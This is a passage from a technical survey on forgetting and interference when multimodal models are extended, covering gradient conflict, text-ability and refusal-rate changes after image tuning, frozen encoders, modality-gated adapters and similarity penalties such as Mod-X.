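| OmniDiffusion | −2.4 | −10.0 | −1.0 | −7.2 |
| Janus-Pro | About 0 | −4.5 | Within 0.2 | −10.1 |
| BAGEL | 0 | Within 0.3 | Within 0.2 | −4.7 |

In both directions, damage across modalities was largest in Chameleon, which shares the most between modalities, and smallest in BAGEL, which shares the least. The order was different for forgetting within understanding. Janus-Pro forgot earlier question-answering tasks almost as badly as Chameleon did, although personalisation hardly affected it. Separating modalities also did not protect BAGEL from forgetting within one of them. After it had learned all 19 concepts, its Q-Align score for the first had fallen by 89%.

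Janus-Pro's near-zero average change also combines gains and losses. Personalisation raised its scores by 2.0 points on medical questions and 1.4 on satellite images, and lowered its score on driving scenes by 2.4.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the placement or size of the adapters could explain the differences. In Chameleon, OmniDiffusion and Janus-Pro, the personalisation adapter was entirely inside the shared transformer and had 37 to 43 million trainable parameters. Adapters with similar placement and size therefore led to a loss of 3.6 points in one model and almost none in another. BAGEL's adapter had 12.6 million parameters, all in weights that only image generation uses, so it could not affect understanding. The zero for BAGEL confirms that the separation works as designed, but it does not independently measure how sharing affects interference.

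The check also complicates the claim that parameter sharing explains the order. The adapter changed a shared transformer in the first three models, so any effect of separation in Janus-Pro must come from its separate visual encoder and image tokenizer. The models also differ in pretraining, initial ability and training settings. For personalisation, Wang and colleagues trained Chameleon at three times Janus-Pro's learning rate for a tenth as many steps. They chose the best settings for each model by grid search, so the comparison is fair as a test of practical use but does not isolate the effect of architecture. A cleaner test would be to pretrain two versions of one model that differ only in which weights the modalities share.

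Both studies found that Janus-Pro could learn to generate new kinds of images without a general loss of understanding, and that recently trained abilities are more fragile than those from pretraining. In Chameleon, training on understanding damaged personalised pictures almost three times as much as ordinary ones. Among the understanding tasks, Janus-Pro lost 0.1 points on a task where it had gained 1.6, but 17.3 points on one where it had gained 45.8. This pattern is partly arithmetic, since a task with a small gain has little new ability to lose.

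The two studies found different results when image training followed training on text answers. Wang and colleagues personalised models that had already learned the seven understanding tasks, yet Janus-Pro did not collapse as it did in Colasurdo's chains. Their learning rate for personalisation was a tenth of the one in Colasurdo's main runs. Their two training stages also used different adapter layouts, so the second stage probably did not continue training exactly the same matrices. If reusing an adapter causes the collapse, that would explain the different results, but no experiment has yet changed only this factor.

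### Gradient conflict during joint training

Researchers often attribute interference between understanding and generation to gradient conflict, meaning that the gradients of the two losses have a negative cosine similarity. For example, Wei, Munir and Marculescu (2025) found forgetting across modalities in unified models and proposed gradient conflict as an explanation.

Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Mitigating Task Objective Conflicts for Continual Learning in Unified Multimodal Models*, measured how much the gradients for understanding and generation conflicted while Janus-Pro trained on both tasks. At intervals, they compared the gradients from one batch of each task and found an average cosine of −0.13 (an angle of about 98°). They also measured the understanding loss before and after a single generation step, and the observed change correlated at 0.84 with the first-order prediction from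 the gradients.

Zhang and Tang also compared causal attention, which Janus-Pro uses, with full attention. Causal attention lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Full attention also lets it draw on later ones, which is useful for diagnosis but could reveal the tokens the model is supposed to predict. With the same weights and data, the average cosine was −0.07 with full attention and −0.13 with causal attention. They do not treat this difference as a general property of causal attention.

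Averages over whole batches hide much of the variation between token pairs. Among pairs of one text token and one image token, 68% had gradients that conflicted and 32% had gradients that reinforced each other. In *Beyond Layers*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) mapped the conflict by position in the image. Show-o and Janus-Pro both represent an image as a grid of tokens, numbered in the map row by row from the top. Janus-Pro also generates the tokens in this order, whereas Show-o fills in masked tokens across the whole image over several steps. The table shows the average cosine with the understanding gradient for each quarter of the grid.

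| Model | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Janus-Pro | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.01 |

Tokens near the top have larger gradients, but about 80% of the position effect in Show-o and 76% in Janus-Pro remained after rescaling the gradients at each position to the same size. Conflict was also stronger at positions whose tokens carried more information about the image's overall content. Jiang and colleagues attribute the weaker conflict in Janus-Pro to its separate understanding encoder, since understanding never uses the tokens that generation produces, but the models also differ in other ways, including size.

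These measurements alone do not show that a model will forget. Suppose the gradients for understanding and generation have equal lengths and a cosine of −0.13. A small generation step then undoes 13% of the progress that an understanding step of the same size makes. If training continues on both tasks, understanding still improves, but more slowly. If the understanding data are removed, nothing offsets the harm from generation steps, but that harm does not necessarily accumulate, because the gradients change direction as the weights move, and a later generation step may improve understanding.

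Lower scores after joint training are evidence of competition between tasks rather than forgetting. Zhang and Tang found that a jointly trained model scored lower on all five benchmarks than models trained separately on each task. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images, it scored 36.3 instead of 38.5. Some of the differences were small enough to be noise. Zhang and Tang say that forgetting requires a substantial and lasting loss of an ability the model already had.

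The measured conflict also depends on the data. *PairUni* (2025) reports that the cosine between understanding and generation gradients rises when the two batches have related content, so unrelated batches can make the same model seem more conflicted. *Uni-X* (2025) argues from measurements in several models that lower conflict is associated with more positive transfer, but this correlation does not establish that reducing conflict would improve a model.

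Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?*, trained small transformers to draw coloured grids from descriptions and answer questions about them. Across 63 training configurations, the amount of conflict between the two tasks' gradients early in training correlated only weakly with final performance (−0.20, with a confidence interval that included zero). To test whether the conflict affected performance, they then removed the conflicting part of the generation gradient at every step. Average accuracy on the two tasks changed by 0.2 percentage points, far less than the variation between random seeds.

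That intervention had little conflict to remove. The models had 3 to 7 million parameters, and the average cosine between their gradients was about zero in ordinary training. A similar intervention helped in *Beyond Layers*, where the conflict was larger. Show-o had an MME score of 1,339 after joint training, compared with 1,431 for a model trained only on understanding. Removing the conflicting part of the gradient at the worst image positions raised the score to 1,418, compared with 1,364 when the same number of positions were chosen at random. Large conflicts can therefore lower performance, but neither experiment measured forgetting after one kind of data was removed from training.

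### Text ability and refusals after multimodal tuning

Many multimodal models begin as text-only language models. Developers attach an image or audio encoder and train the combined system on image-text or audio-text pairs, often changing the language model's weights too. In *Is Extending Modality The Right Path Towards Omni-Modality?*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared publicly released models of this kind with the corresponding language models on text alone.

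The table shows some of their results as percentages. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit. HumanEval+ measures the share of programming problems solved at the first attempt. HarmBench measures the share of harmful requests that succeed, so a higher number means weaker refusals.

| Model | Added modality | MMLU | IFEval | MATH | HumanEval+ | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
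| **Qwen2-7B-Instruct** | None | 66.2 | 58.2 | 60.0 | 54.2 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Images and video | 66.5 | 48.6 | 49.8 | 37.6 | 11.4 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | Video | 66.6 | 48.8 | 47.2 | 41.8 | 36.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Images | 65.4 | 28.6 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 34.1 |
| **Vicuna-7B** | None | 45.5 | 41.8 | 6.1 | 8.0 | 24.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Images | 48.9 | 37.6 | 19.6 | 6.8 | 44.4 |
| **Qwen-7B-Chat** | None | 38.4 | 25.7 | 8.6 | 0.0 | 8.2 |
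| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Audio | 41.9 | 19.4 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Qwen2-72B-Instruct** | None | 79.0 | 81.4 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | Images | 81.5 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 47.7 | 11.2 |

Adding images lowered instruction following in every case and mathematics performance in all but one. Factual knowledge, as measured by MMLU, held up in every case, so a developer who tested only with MMLU would miss these losses.

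Refusals became weaker in four of the six multimodal models. In Qwen2-VL-72B, the success rate of harmful requests rose from 1.5% to 11.2%. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues write that safety declined in every model except Qwen2-VL-7B, but in their table the rate for the audio model fell from 8.2% to zero. That fall may not reflect better refusals, because the audio model also followed instructions poorly and may have been unable to carry out the harmful requests. It is also the only audio model in the comparison, so these results are weak evidence about audio in general.

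The comparisons do not isolate the effect of images or sound. Qwen2-VL's developers trained it on over 1.4 trillion multimodal tokens and may also have used different instructions or safety data from those used for the text-only model. A controlled study would tune two copies of one language model for the same number of steps, one with images and the other with text descriptions in place of the images.

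Other measurements suggest that details of the training explain part of the loss. *Creation-MMBench* (2025) found that open models did consistently worse on a text-only test of creative writing than the language models they were built from. Its researchers suggest that the image instructions, which were all of similar length, may have left the models less able to handle detail in longer texts. *Bridging Writing Manner Gap in Visual Instruction Tuning by Creating LLM-aligned Instructions* (2025) rewrote the training answers in the language model's own style, and models trained on the rewritten answers did better on two tests of text conversation than models trained on the originals. At least some of the loss therefore comes from how the training answers are written rather than from the presence of images.

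The training method and the choice of layers can also affect text performance. *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* (2025) compared supervised training with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers. The DPO models did better on MMLU, while results on common-sense and arithmetic tests were similar. In *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026), a LLaVA model scored 41.6% on MMLU when all its layers were tuned, 41.4% when only the "abstraction layers" were tuned, and 35.5% when only the remaining layers were tuned. Tuning fewer layers therefore does not always preserve text performance better. In a second model, the three choices gave scores within 0.3 points of each other.

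Training on text alone can improve performance on image tasks. Mistral trained two multimodal models with reinforcement learning on text-only problems and reported in *Magistral* (2025) that scores did not fall on most image benchmarks. The score on MMMU rose by 5 points to 70%. The largest gains were on scientific questions that need reasoning in text, so the training seems to have improved a skill that text and image questions share. The result is weaker evidence about tasks that depend mainly on seeing fine detail.

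### Erased abilities and shifted outputs

A model can fail a test because training has destroyed an ability, or because the model still has the ability but now answers in the wrong form. LLaVA-OneVision scored almost as well as its language model on MMLU, but given ten attempts at each programming problem, it solved none, while the language model solved 93%. A failure this complete may mean that LLaVA-OneVision no longer wrote its answers in a form the test could run.

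Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, studied this distinction by training LLaVA-OneVision on five skills in turn, including recognising birds, counting objects and reading clocks. They also tested it on eight image-and-text benchmarks that were not part of the training. When they trained all the language model's weights, the average score on these benchmarks fell by 23.3 points from an initial 76.4. Scores fell sharply after the model learned to count, then partly recovered when it trained on medical questions, although the training included no old data.

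To find out why, they gave the model photographs to caption and measured the probability it assigned to number words and digits. This probability rose during training on counting, and the rise had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the loss on the other benchmarks. One caption read "There are 2 photos in the photo". The model could still recognise what was in pictures, but it had started to treat captioning as a counting task.

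Training only the attention weights taught the model to count with little increase in its use of number words and almost no loss on other benchmarks. A penalty that kept output probabilities close to those of the previous model also limited both effects, even when training changed the feed-forward layers. These results support the idea that a shift in outputs causes much of the forgetting. The correlation between the bias toward number words and the benchmark losses would be weaker evidence on its own, because both grow as training continues.

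Wang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Janus-Pro. After the captioning task, its accuracy on MMBench, a multiple-choice test about images, fell from 84.8% to 17.5%, which is worse than guessing among four options. Later training on question answering brought MMBench accuracy back to within 0.6% of its peak. But the model's MMMU score fell from 24.9% after captioning to 15.7% by the end, so restoring the form of the answers did not restore all of the model's performance.

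In Colasurdo's chain B, the image run raised English perplexity to 1,950. The third run, on Welsh articles, then lowered it to 12.37 and returned POPE and MME scores to about their original levels. The Welsh articles cannot have retaught the model English from nothing, so most of its English must have survived the image run.

This is less surprising given the method. LoRA left the original weights unchanged, so they still held the original model's English. The third run also included a penalty that pulled text predictions towards those of the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning updates all the weights and has no such penalty, so the damage may be harder to reverse.

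The collapse also involved more than a general preference for white space. If the model had put 95% of its probability on a line break at every position and otherwise predicted as before, perplexity on all ordinary text would have risen about 20-fold. In chain A, English perplexity rose 19-fold, close to that estimate, but Welsh perplexity rose 485-fold, so the image training must have affected Welsh in some further way.

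Skills that only the adapter had learned survived later training much less well. Chain A ended with a Welsh perplexity of 40.80, almost the same as the original model's 40.7, so the final run on medical text restored English but left no measurable trace of the Welsh training. Chain B kept more of its first task, ending with a medical perplexity of 10.91, between the 8.67 it had reached earlier and the original 12.8. Welsh training alone had lowered medical perplexity only to 12.07 in chain A, so some of chain B's medical training probably survived.

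Researchers could separate the two kinds of failure more clearly by blocking the damaged model from producing line breaks, rescaling the remaining probabilities and measuring perplexity again. If English perplexity returned to about 12, the ability would have been intact and only the output probabilities would have shifted. They could also retrain the model on a little Welsh and compare how many steps it needed to regain its earlier score with how many a model learning Welsh for the first time needed to reach it. The type of failure affects how much work a repair takes. A short training run on other text may be enough to restore English, but restoring lost Welsh will probably require the Welsh data again.

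## Freezing the modalities that must not change

The penalty that protected Janus-Pro's English discouraged changes to its text predictions but still allowed them. Freezing is stricter. If an update changes none of the weights that process an old input and adds no steps to that processing, the model gives that input the same embedding as before.

### What a frozen encoder guarantees

In a model with separate encoders, the guarantee depends on which are frozen. Freezing the image encoder keeps every photograph's embedding the same, so a stored index still matches the current model's output. If the text encoder is frozen too, all similarities between photographs and captions stay the same, and the stability condition holds exactly.

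If only the image encoder or only the text encoder is frozen, training can still misalign the two, as in the two-dimensional example where only the captions turned. A team adding sound to its photo search can avoid this by freezing both encoders and training only the new audio encoder to match the fixed text embeddings.

Freezing an encoder's weights does not always keep its outputs unchanged. Batch-normalisation layers, which some networks contain, keep running averages of their inputs and can update them during training without a gradient step. New trainable parts placed after a frozen encoder also change the final embedding. PROOF and RAPF added such parts to CLIP and lost most of its accuracy on other photographs, even though they left its weights unchanged.

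### Which encoders earlier methods froze

Researchers first froze encoders in contrastive training to get better results, not to protect old outputs. In *LiT*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2021) froze a pretrained image encoder and trained a new text encoder to match it, a method they call locked-image tuning. After training on a dataset of 4 billion image-text pairs, the model classified 70.1% of ImageNet photographs correctly from written class names. When the image encoder started from the same weights but could change during training, the model classified 57.2% correctly.

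The frozen version fitted its training pairs less well but did better on MSCOCO captions, which were not in its training data. Zhai and colleagues also found that contrastive training made the image encoder's representations less general. But freezing had no clear advantage for retrieval, and models with a trainable image encoder sometimes overtook those with a frozen one after long training.

Later methods froze different parts:

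| Method | Frozen | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| LiT (2021) | Image encoder | Text encoder |
| APE (2022) | Image and text encoders | A small network after the text encoder |
| ImageBind (2023) | Image and text encoders | Audio, depth, thermal and motion encoders |
| LanguageBind (2023) | Text encoder | Video, infrared, depth and audio encoders, through LoRA |

Only ImageBind and LanguageBind started with an image-text alignment that training could have damaged. Girdhar and colleagues took ImageBind's image and text encoders from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, and report that ImageBind matches OpenCLIP on image and video tasks. Zhu and colleagues started from OpenCLIP's weights when they trained LanguageBind's encoders, so the video encoder moves away from the original image encoder. A team that keeps using the original image encoder can still search its photos as before, because neither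 that encoder nor the text encoder has changed.

*APE* (Rosenfeld, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2022) points out that freezing both encoders should allow new modalities to be added without affecting existing alignment, but does not test this. Each new modality would need its own small network, because retraining the one that follows the text encoder would change the embedding of every caption.

*OneEncoder* (Faye, Azzag and Lebbah, 2024) trains a projection of 4 million parameters, shared by all modalities, on image-text pairs, then freezes it before adding other modalities. To add audio or video, it trains an alignment layer of 65,792 parameters in front of the frozen projection. Images and text bypass that layer, so their embeddings should not change.

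### A frozen text model as the target

Omni-Embed-Mini extends this approach to a full language model. Kurpath and colleagues froze Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a text embedding model, and added support for speech, other audio, images, video and document pages. Each input goes through a media encoder, and a small network called a projector turns the encoder's output into tokens for the text model. The text model processes these tokens as it does word tokens, and its last output vector becomes the embedding.

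For each training item, a larger model writes a detailed caption. The frozen text model embeds this caption to give a fixed target $t_i$, and it embeds the media tokens to give $s_i$. In simplified form, the loss for one item is

$$L_i = L_{\text{contrastive}} + \left(1 - s_i^\top t_i\right).$$

The first term separates matching from mismatched pairs, and the second pulls the item directly towards its own caption. Gradients pass back through the text model to reach the projectors, but training does not update the text model. The targets therefore stay fixed, so the researchers can compute them once and store them.

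Kurpath and colleagues update only the projectors during the first fifth of training, then also add LoRA to the media encoders. The LoRA updates cannot affect text, because text never passes through those encoders. Altogether, they train 68 million of the model's 935 million parameters.

On eight English text-retrieval tasks, the model has an average nDCG@10 of 49.57. This measure runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results. The score was the same across training runs with different random seeds, as expected if training cannot affect text.

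But the paper's table lists a score of 49.45 for the original text model, although its weights are identical. For a larger version, built on a frozen vision-language model, the corresponding scores are 47.94 and 47.09. Differences in the evaluation set-up are the most likely explanation. Benchmark scores can therefore differ by almost a point without any change in the weights, so comparing them is a poor test of whether training has left a model exactly as it was.

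The table compares both versions with two larger open models, using average benchmark scores. Metrics differ between columns.

| Model | Parameters | Text | Speech | Other audio | Images | Video | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni-Embed-Mini-0.9B | 0.9 billion | 49.6 | 43.3 | 33.4 | 26.3 | 18.5 | 46.9 |
| Omni-Embed-Mini-2.3B | 2.4 billion | 47.9 | 48.9 | 33.4 | 64.8 | 55.2 | 58.1 |
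| omni-embed-nemotron-3B | 4.7 billion | 50.5 | 52.9 | 44.0 | 48.2 | 34.9 | 59.6 |
| e5-omni-7B | 8.9 billion | 45.3 | 54.9 | 43.3 | 68.4 | 44.7 | 61.0 |

The smaller version does well on text but trails both larger models on everything else. Kurpath and colleagues attribute its low image and video scores to a small vision encoder and limited training data. The larger version has a native vision encoder and does much better on images and video, but it still trails on speech and other audio.

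Kurpath and colleagues also report that the larger version has a higher overall average than Gemini Embedding 2 (51.4 against 49.5). That comparison is doubtful because, in their tests, Gemini matched only 2.8% of MSCOCO images to the right caption but found the right image for 74.6% of captions. A gap this large between the two directions suggests a fault in the evaluation.

The averages understate the weakness in audio search. Given a caption from Clotho, a dataset of described recordings, the smaller version placed the right recording in its top five results 9.2% of the time. The figure was 42.1% for e5-omni-7B and 58.7% for MS-CLAP 2022, a specialist audio-text model with about a fifth as many parameters as Omni-Embed-Mini-0.9B.

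### Why LoRA on a shared model changes text

LoRA in the media encoders does not affect text, but LoRA inside the text model does, because the added matrix $BA$ acts on every input to a layer, whatever its modality. The output for a text token with features $x$ stays the same only if $BAx$ is zero or later layers cancel the change, and nothing in audio training requires either.

The worked update of the text map was in effect a LoRA update of rank 1. The original matrix was the identity, and training added

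$$BA = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The old caption moved from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 0.3)$, even though every entry of the original matrix was still there.

Kurpath and colleagues measured the effect by adding LoRA to the otherwise frozen backbone of each model. The table shows how the scores changed.

| Tested on | 0.9B version | 2.3B version |
|---|---|---|
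| Text | −3.13 | −0.65 |
| Speech | +2.67 | −10.53 |
| Other audio | +1.10 | −8.40 |
| Images | +3.81 | −0.46 |
| Video | +5.66 | −0.58 |
| Documents | +4.06 | −0.08 |

In the smaller model, freezing protected text performance but lowered scores on the other modalities compared with training without freezing. The loss on text without freezing is clear, because the frozen model's text score does not vary between runs. Some of the gains on the other modalities are less certain. For example, audio scores in a similar configuration had a standard deviation of 0.59 points across three seeds.

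In the larger model, backbone LoRA made every score worse, so there was no such trade-off. Kurpath and colleagues suggest that the LoRA training disturbed the alignment the projectors had learned. The comparison does not show whether different LoRA settings would have avoided this.

*Modality-Gated Deep Adapters* (Tonmoy, Hoque and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Omni-Embed-Audio has a frozen backbone with trained LoRA in every attention layer. It retrieves at roughly chance level before this training and near the state of the art afterwards, so the LoRA must have changed its text embeddings substantially.

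Switching off LoRA for text inputs would restore the original text embeddings, but training would have to use those embeddings as targets. If LoRA were active for captions during training and inactive for queries afterwards, training would align the recordings with text embeddings that the deployed model never produces.

### Adapters that run only for the new modality

Tonmoy and colleagues build this switch into the model. They start from Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, which embeds text, images and video with a 28-layer transformer, and freeze all its weights. A frozen audio encoder processes each recording, and a trained connector turns the encoder's output into 64 tokens for the transformer.

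They then add an adapter, a small trainable network, after every transformer layer. If $h$ is a token's vector of 2,048 numbers after a layer, the adapter computes

$$A(h) = W_{\text{up}}\,\sigma\!\left(W_{\text{down}}\,\mathrm{LN}(h)\right).$$

Layer normalisation (LN) puts the vector on a standard scale. The matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ compresses it to 384 numbers, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ transforms them, and $W_{\text{up}}$ expands the result back to 2,048. Each layer has its own adapter, and the adapters have 44.2 million parameters in total.

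A gate determines whether the adapter runs:

$$h \leftarrow \begin{cases} h + A(h) & \text{if the gate is open,} \\ h & \text{if the gate is closed.} \end{cases}$$

The gate is open for recordings and closed for text, photographs and videos. It is hard-coded, so training does not change it. The adapters resemble expert layers trained for each modality, except that Tonmoy and colleagues add them to an already trained model.

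$W_{\text{up}}$ is zero at the start of training, so even an open gate has no effect. This gives audio training a stable start, but once $W_{\text{up}}$ has changed, only the closed gate protects old inputs.

A photograph's tokens enter the first layer unchanged, because the components that produce them are frozen. The layer applies its original weights, and because the gate is closed, the result passes to the next layer without the adapter running. The same happens at every layer, so the final embedding is identical to the original model's, regardless of how long the adapters trained or what they learned.

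When the gate is closed, the program returns the original layer's output without running the adapter. This is a stronger safeguard than multiplying the adapter's output by zero, which would still run the adapter and could produce errors. In floating-point arithmetic, for instance, zero times infinity gives NaN (not a number).

Tonmoy and colleagues also hold the gate open throughout each audio training step so that the adapters work with gradient checkpointing. This common way to save memory discards some layer outputs and recomputes them when calculating gradients. If the gate closed before the recomputation, the adapters would be missing from it and the gradients would be wrong. Trying to encode text while the gate is open causes an error, which prevents the adapters from altering the caption targets.

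### Testing for exact equality

Tonmoy and colleagues also trained a second set of adapters for thermal images, with a separate gate. They loaded both sets into one model and compared its outputs with those the proof predicts. The table shows the largest absolute difference between corresponding numbers.

| Input | Open gate | Compared with | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None | Original model | 0 |
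| Photograph | None | Original model | 0 |
| Video | None | Original model | 0 |
| Recording | Audio | Model with audio adapters only | 0 |
| Thermal image | Thermal | Model with thermal adapters only | 0 |
| Thermal image | Thermal | Original model | 0.10 |

The last row is a control confirming that the thermal adapters were active. In other tests, no original weight had changed after any training run, and the released audio model produced the same text and image embeddings with or without the adapters attached.

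The tests with both sets loaded used only one input of each kind, so they cannot establish a general guarantee by themselves. The proof covers the other inputs, and the tests check for mistakes in the program. Exact equality also requires the same numerical precision, software and batch composition in both runs. Different hardware could introduce rounding differences, as it could with the original model.

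The guarantee does not extend to mixed inputs. If a query combines a recording with the words "the same engine, but idling", the audio gate is open and the adapters process the text tokens too. The original model could not accept recordings, so there is no old embedding for such a query to match. But if a team has indexed silent videos and later encodes them together with their soundtracks, the new embeddings could differ from the stored ones. An input that opened two gates, such as a recording with a thermal image, would receive both adapters' additions. Tonmoy and colleagues neither trained nor tested this combination.

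The model receives thermal images in the same format as ordinary photographs. The program cannot distinguish the two by their contents, so the caller has to choose the thermal encoding function, which opens the gate. Choosing this function amounts to providing a label, although Tonmoy and colleagues contrast their method with earlier ones that need task labels. In the released code, the check for a gate left open by mistake covers only audio.

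### What the adapters add

To measure the benefit for audio, Tonmoy and colleagues trained models with and without adapters on the same 45,000 AudioCaps examples for 800 steps. The control trained only the connector. Audio-to-text R@10 was higher with adapters for all three random seeds:

| Run | Connector only | Connector and adapters | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 66.5% | 3.4 |
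| 2 | 60.8% | 65.5% | 4.6 |
| 3 | 59.5% | 64.9% | 5.4 |

The gains are calculated from unrounded scores. In one run, adapters with a width of 128 instead of 384 gave a gain of only 2.5 points, so the benefit grew with adapter size.

The adapter models also had more trainable parameters (60.6 million versus 16.4 million). In earlier experiments, widening the connector did not improve retrieval, which suggests that it matters where parameters are added. The researchers did not train a version with the same adapters and no gate, so the experiment cannot show whether, or by how much, the gate reduces audio performance.

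The adapters' advantage in audio-to-text retrieval mostly disappeared in the released models, which were trained on far more data and then trained further on AudioCaps. The adapter model's R@10 was 74.3%, compared with 74.1% for its connector-only predecessor. Text-to-audio R@10 rose from 74.6% to 77.5%. Adapters therefore seem useful for audio, but the gains in the controlled experiment do not carry over to every retrieval task.

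On a held-out set of captioned thermal images, thermal-to-text R@10 rose from 22.4% to between 77.7% and 78.5% across three seeds. This much larger gain is not directly comparable with the audio result, because the audio control had a trained connector, whereas the thermal baseline was the original model, which had no thermal training. Most of the gain could come just from training on thermal images, and a separate thermal encoder might have done as well.

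The original model could already do some tasks with thermal images by treating them as photographs. It detected people in them with 95.4% accuracy. With the thermal adapters active, accuracy fell to 94.1%, 94.3% and 91.8% for the three seeds. A team that relies on this ability can keep using the ordinary image function, which leaves the adapters off.

### What freezing costs

Each new modality has to fit into an embedding space the anchor has already fixed. In Omni-Embed-Mini, if the text model gives the captions for two different engine noises almost the same embedding, the two recordings have almost the same target and become harder to tell apart as they get closer to it. Kurpath and colleagues expect problems with anything hard to put into words, such as complex acoustic textures.

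The captions also limit the training data, because one model writes all of them and any detail it tends to miss will be missing throughout. Replacing the datasets' original captions with detailed ones raised the average score for speech, audio, images and video from 23.8 to 30.8. But the share of Clotho descriptions for which the right recording appeared in the top five results fell from 18.9% to 12.6%, perhaps because the long captions differ from the short descriptions used as queries.

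*LiT* shows a similar effect with a frozen image encoder. Zhai and colleagues compared two encoders that had almost the same ImageNet accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. One was trained only on ImageNet, and the other on the much broader ImageNet-21k. After locked-image tuning, the narrower encoder did better on ImageNet (64.3% vs. 55.9%) but worse at matching MSCOCO images to captions (25.4% vs. 30.3%). A team choosing an encoder to freeze should therefore test it on the full range of material the team expects to add.

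Freezing also prevents old modalities from learning from the new data. A photo search that ranks the wrong image first will keep doing so. This may not always matter. In the LoRA experiment by Kurpath and colleagues, text retrieval got worse at both model sizes, so there was no measured improvement in text for freezing to prevent.

The drawback of freezing is more visible in audio search. On AudioCaps, *Fusion Embedding* (2026) reports an audio-to-text R@10 of about 74% for the model with gated adapters, the best result among systems that freeze both the main model and the audio encoder. The next best, jina-embeddings-v5-omni, scores 67.2%. ONE-PEACE, which trains all of its 4 billion parameters and is trained further on similar data, reaches 92%. GLAP, a specialist that trains both its audio and text encoders, scores 91.1%, according to Tonmoy and colleagues.

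These systems also differ in size and training data, so freezing may not explain the whole gap. But a frozen transformer can limit which audio encoders are useful. When Tonmoy and colleagues replaced their audio encoder with Dasheng, which had done better than encoders of the same family in another study of sound retrieval, R@10 fell from 63.1% to 46.9%. The original encoder had been trained with a related language model, which may have made its output easier for the frozen transformer to use, but it was also over seven times as large as Dasheng.

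### Keeping a stored index

The main practical benefit of unchanged outputs is that a team does not have to embed its collection again. *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?* (2026) lists prices of $0.02 and $0.13 per million tokens for two OpenAI text embedding models. At those rates, embedding a billion documents of 500 tokens each would cost $10,000 or $65,000. The paper estimates that embedding a collection this size would take several days on high-end hardware.

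Computing new embeddings may be only a small part of the expense of changing an embedding model. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) describes how each new version can force teams to retrain the other models that use its output, and they may have to do so quickly because there is not enough capacity to keep the old version running.

In *jina-embeddings-v5-omni*, Hönicke, Günther and colleagues (2026) added images, audio and video to an existing Jina AI text embedding model. They froze the text model and the media encoders and trained only the parts connecting them. Jina AI states that text embeddings are bit-identical to those of the earlier model, so customers can switch without reindexing. The text model already had four LoRA adapters for different tasks, which could stay in use because the new training did not change them.

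Another option is to let the model change and then translate between the old and new embedding spaces. *When Embedding Models Meet* (2025) proves that a rotation, possibly with a reflection, can closely align two models if they approximately preserve the same dot products. The job-matching system instead learns a general linear map from new embeddings to the old format, with no measured loss in live tests. *When the Bill Falls* (2026) cites Drift-Adapter, a method that translates each new query and retains 95% to 99% of the R@10 achieved by re-embedding everything.

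Translation lets a team adopt a better model for queries while keeping the old index, but match quality varies. In the SigLIP upgrade, even the best-fitting rotation left R@1 at least 10 points below the score with a new index. Freezing avoids this loss but prevents any improvement in the old modalities.

Preserving every old embedding does not guarantee the same search results. If the team adds recordings to its photograph index, a text query may return a recording where it used to return a photograph, even though the photograph's score has not changed. Searching photographs and recordings separately prevents this.

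The savings last only as long as the team keeps the frozen model. Kurpath and colleagues suggest that Omni-Embed-Mini could adopt a better text model by retraining only the projectors and LoRA. That would reduce the training needed, but the new text model would have its own embedding space, so the team would again have to re-embed its stored text or translate between the two spaces.

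## Limiting what an update may change

Methods less strict than freezing keep training the encoders but restrict only the changes that would disturb relations the model has already learned. Some add a penalty to the loss, and others remove the harmful part of each gradient.

### A penalty on changed similarities

Ni and colleagues designed Mod-X for the staged CLIP training described earlier, which starts with MSCOCO and continues with five parts of Flickr30K. They save a copy of the model before each stage. For every batch, the saved and current models each compute a similarity matrix with images as rows and captions as columns. A penalty discourages the current model's matrix from departing from the saved model's. Colasurdo's text anchor for Janus-Pro uses the same principle with next-token probabilities instead of similarities.

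The saved model makes mistakes on data it has not trained on, and copying them would hinder learning. If the largest entry in a row of the saved matrix does not belong to the image's own caption, Mod-X replaces that row with the current model's row. The two rows are then identical, so the penalty for that image is zero and the model learns from it only through the contrastive loss.

Let $p_i^{\text{old}}$ and $p_i^{\text{new}}$ be the probabilities that the saved and current models assign to the captions for image $i$. The loss is

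$$L = L_{\text{contrastive}} + \alpha \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p_i^{\text{old}} \,\|\, p_i^{\text{new}}\big), \qquad \alpha = 20.$$

The paper writes the divergence directly in terms of similarities. Similarities can be negative, so an implementation has to convert them into probabilities first.

The earlier image has similarities of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 to two others, at a temperature of 0.07. If the current model raises the 0.2 to 0.25, the divergence is 0.044, which adds 0.88 to the loss when $\alpha = 20$. The contrastive loss for this image is 0.44, so the penalty is larger even after this small change.

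The table shows R@1 after the last stage.

| Training | MSCOCO, image to text | MSCOCO, text to image | Flickr30K, image to text | Flickr30K, text to image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In stages, no protection | 6.2% | 4.7% | 20.6% | 16.1% |
| In stages, with Mod-X | 14.5% | 10.1% | 27.9% | 20.2% |
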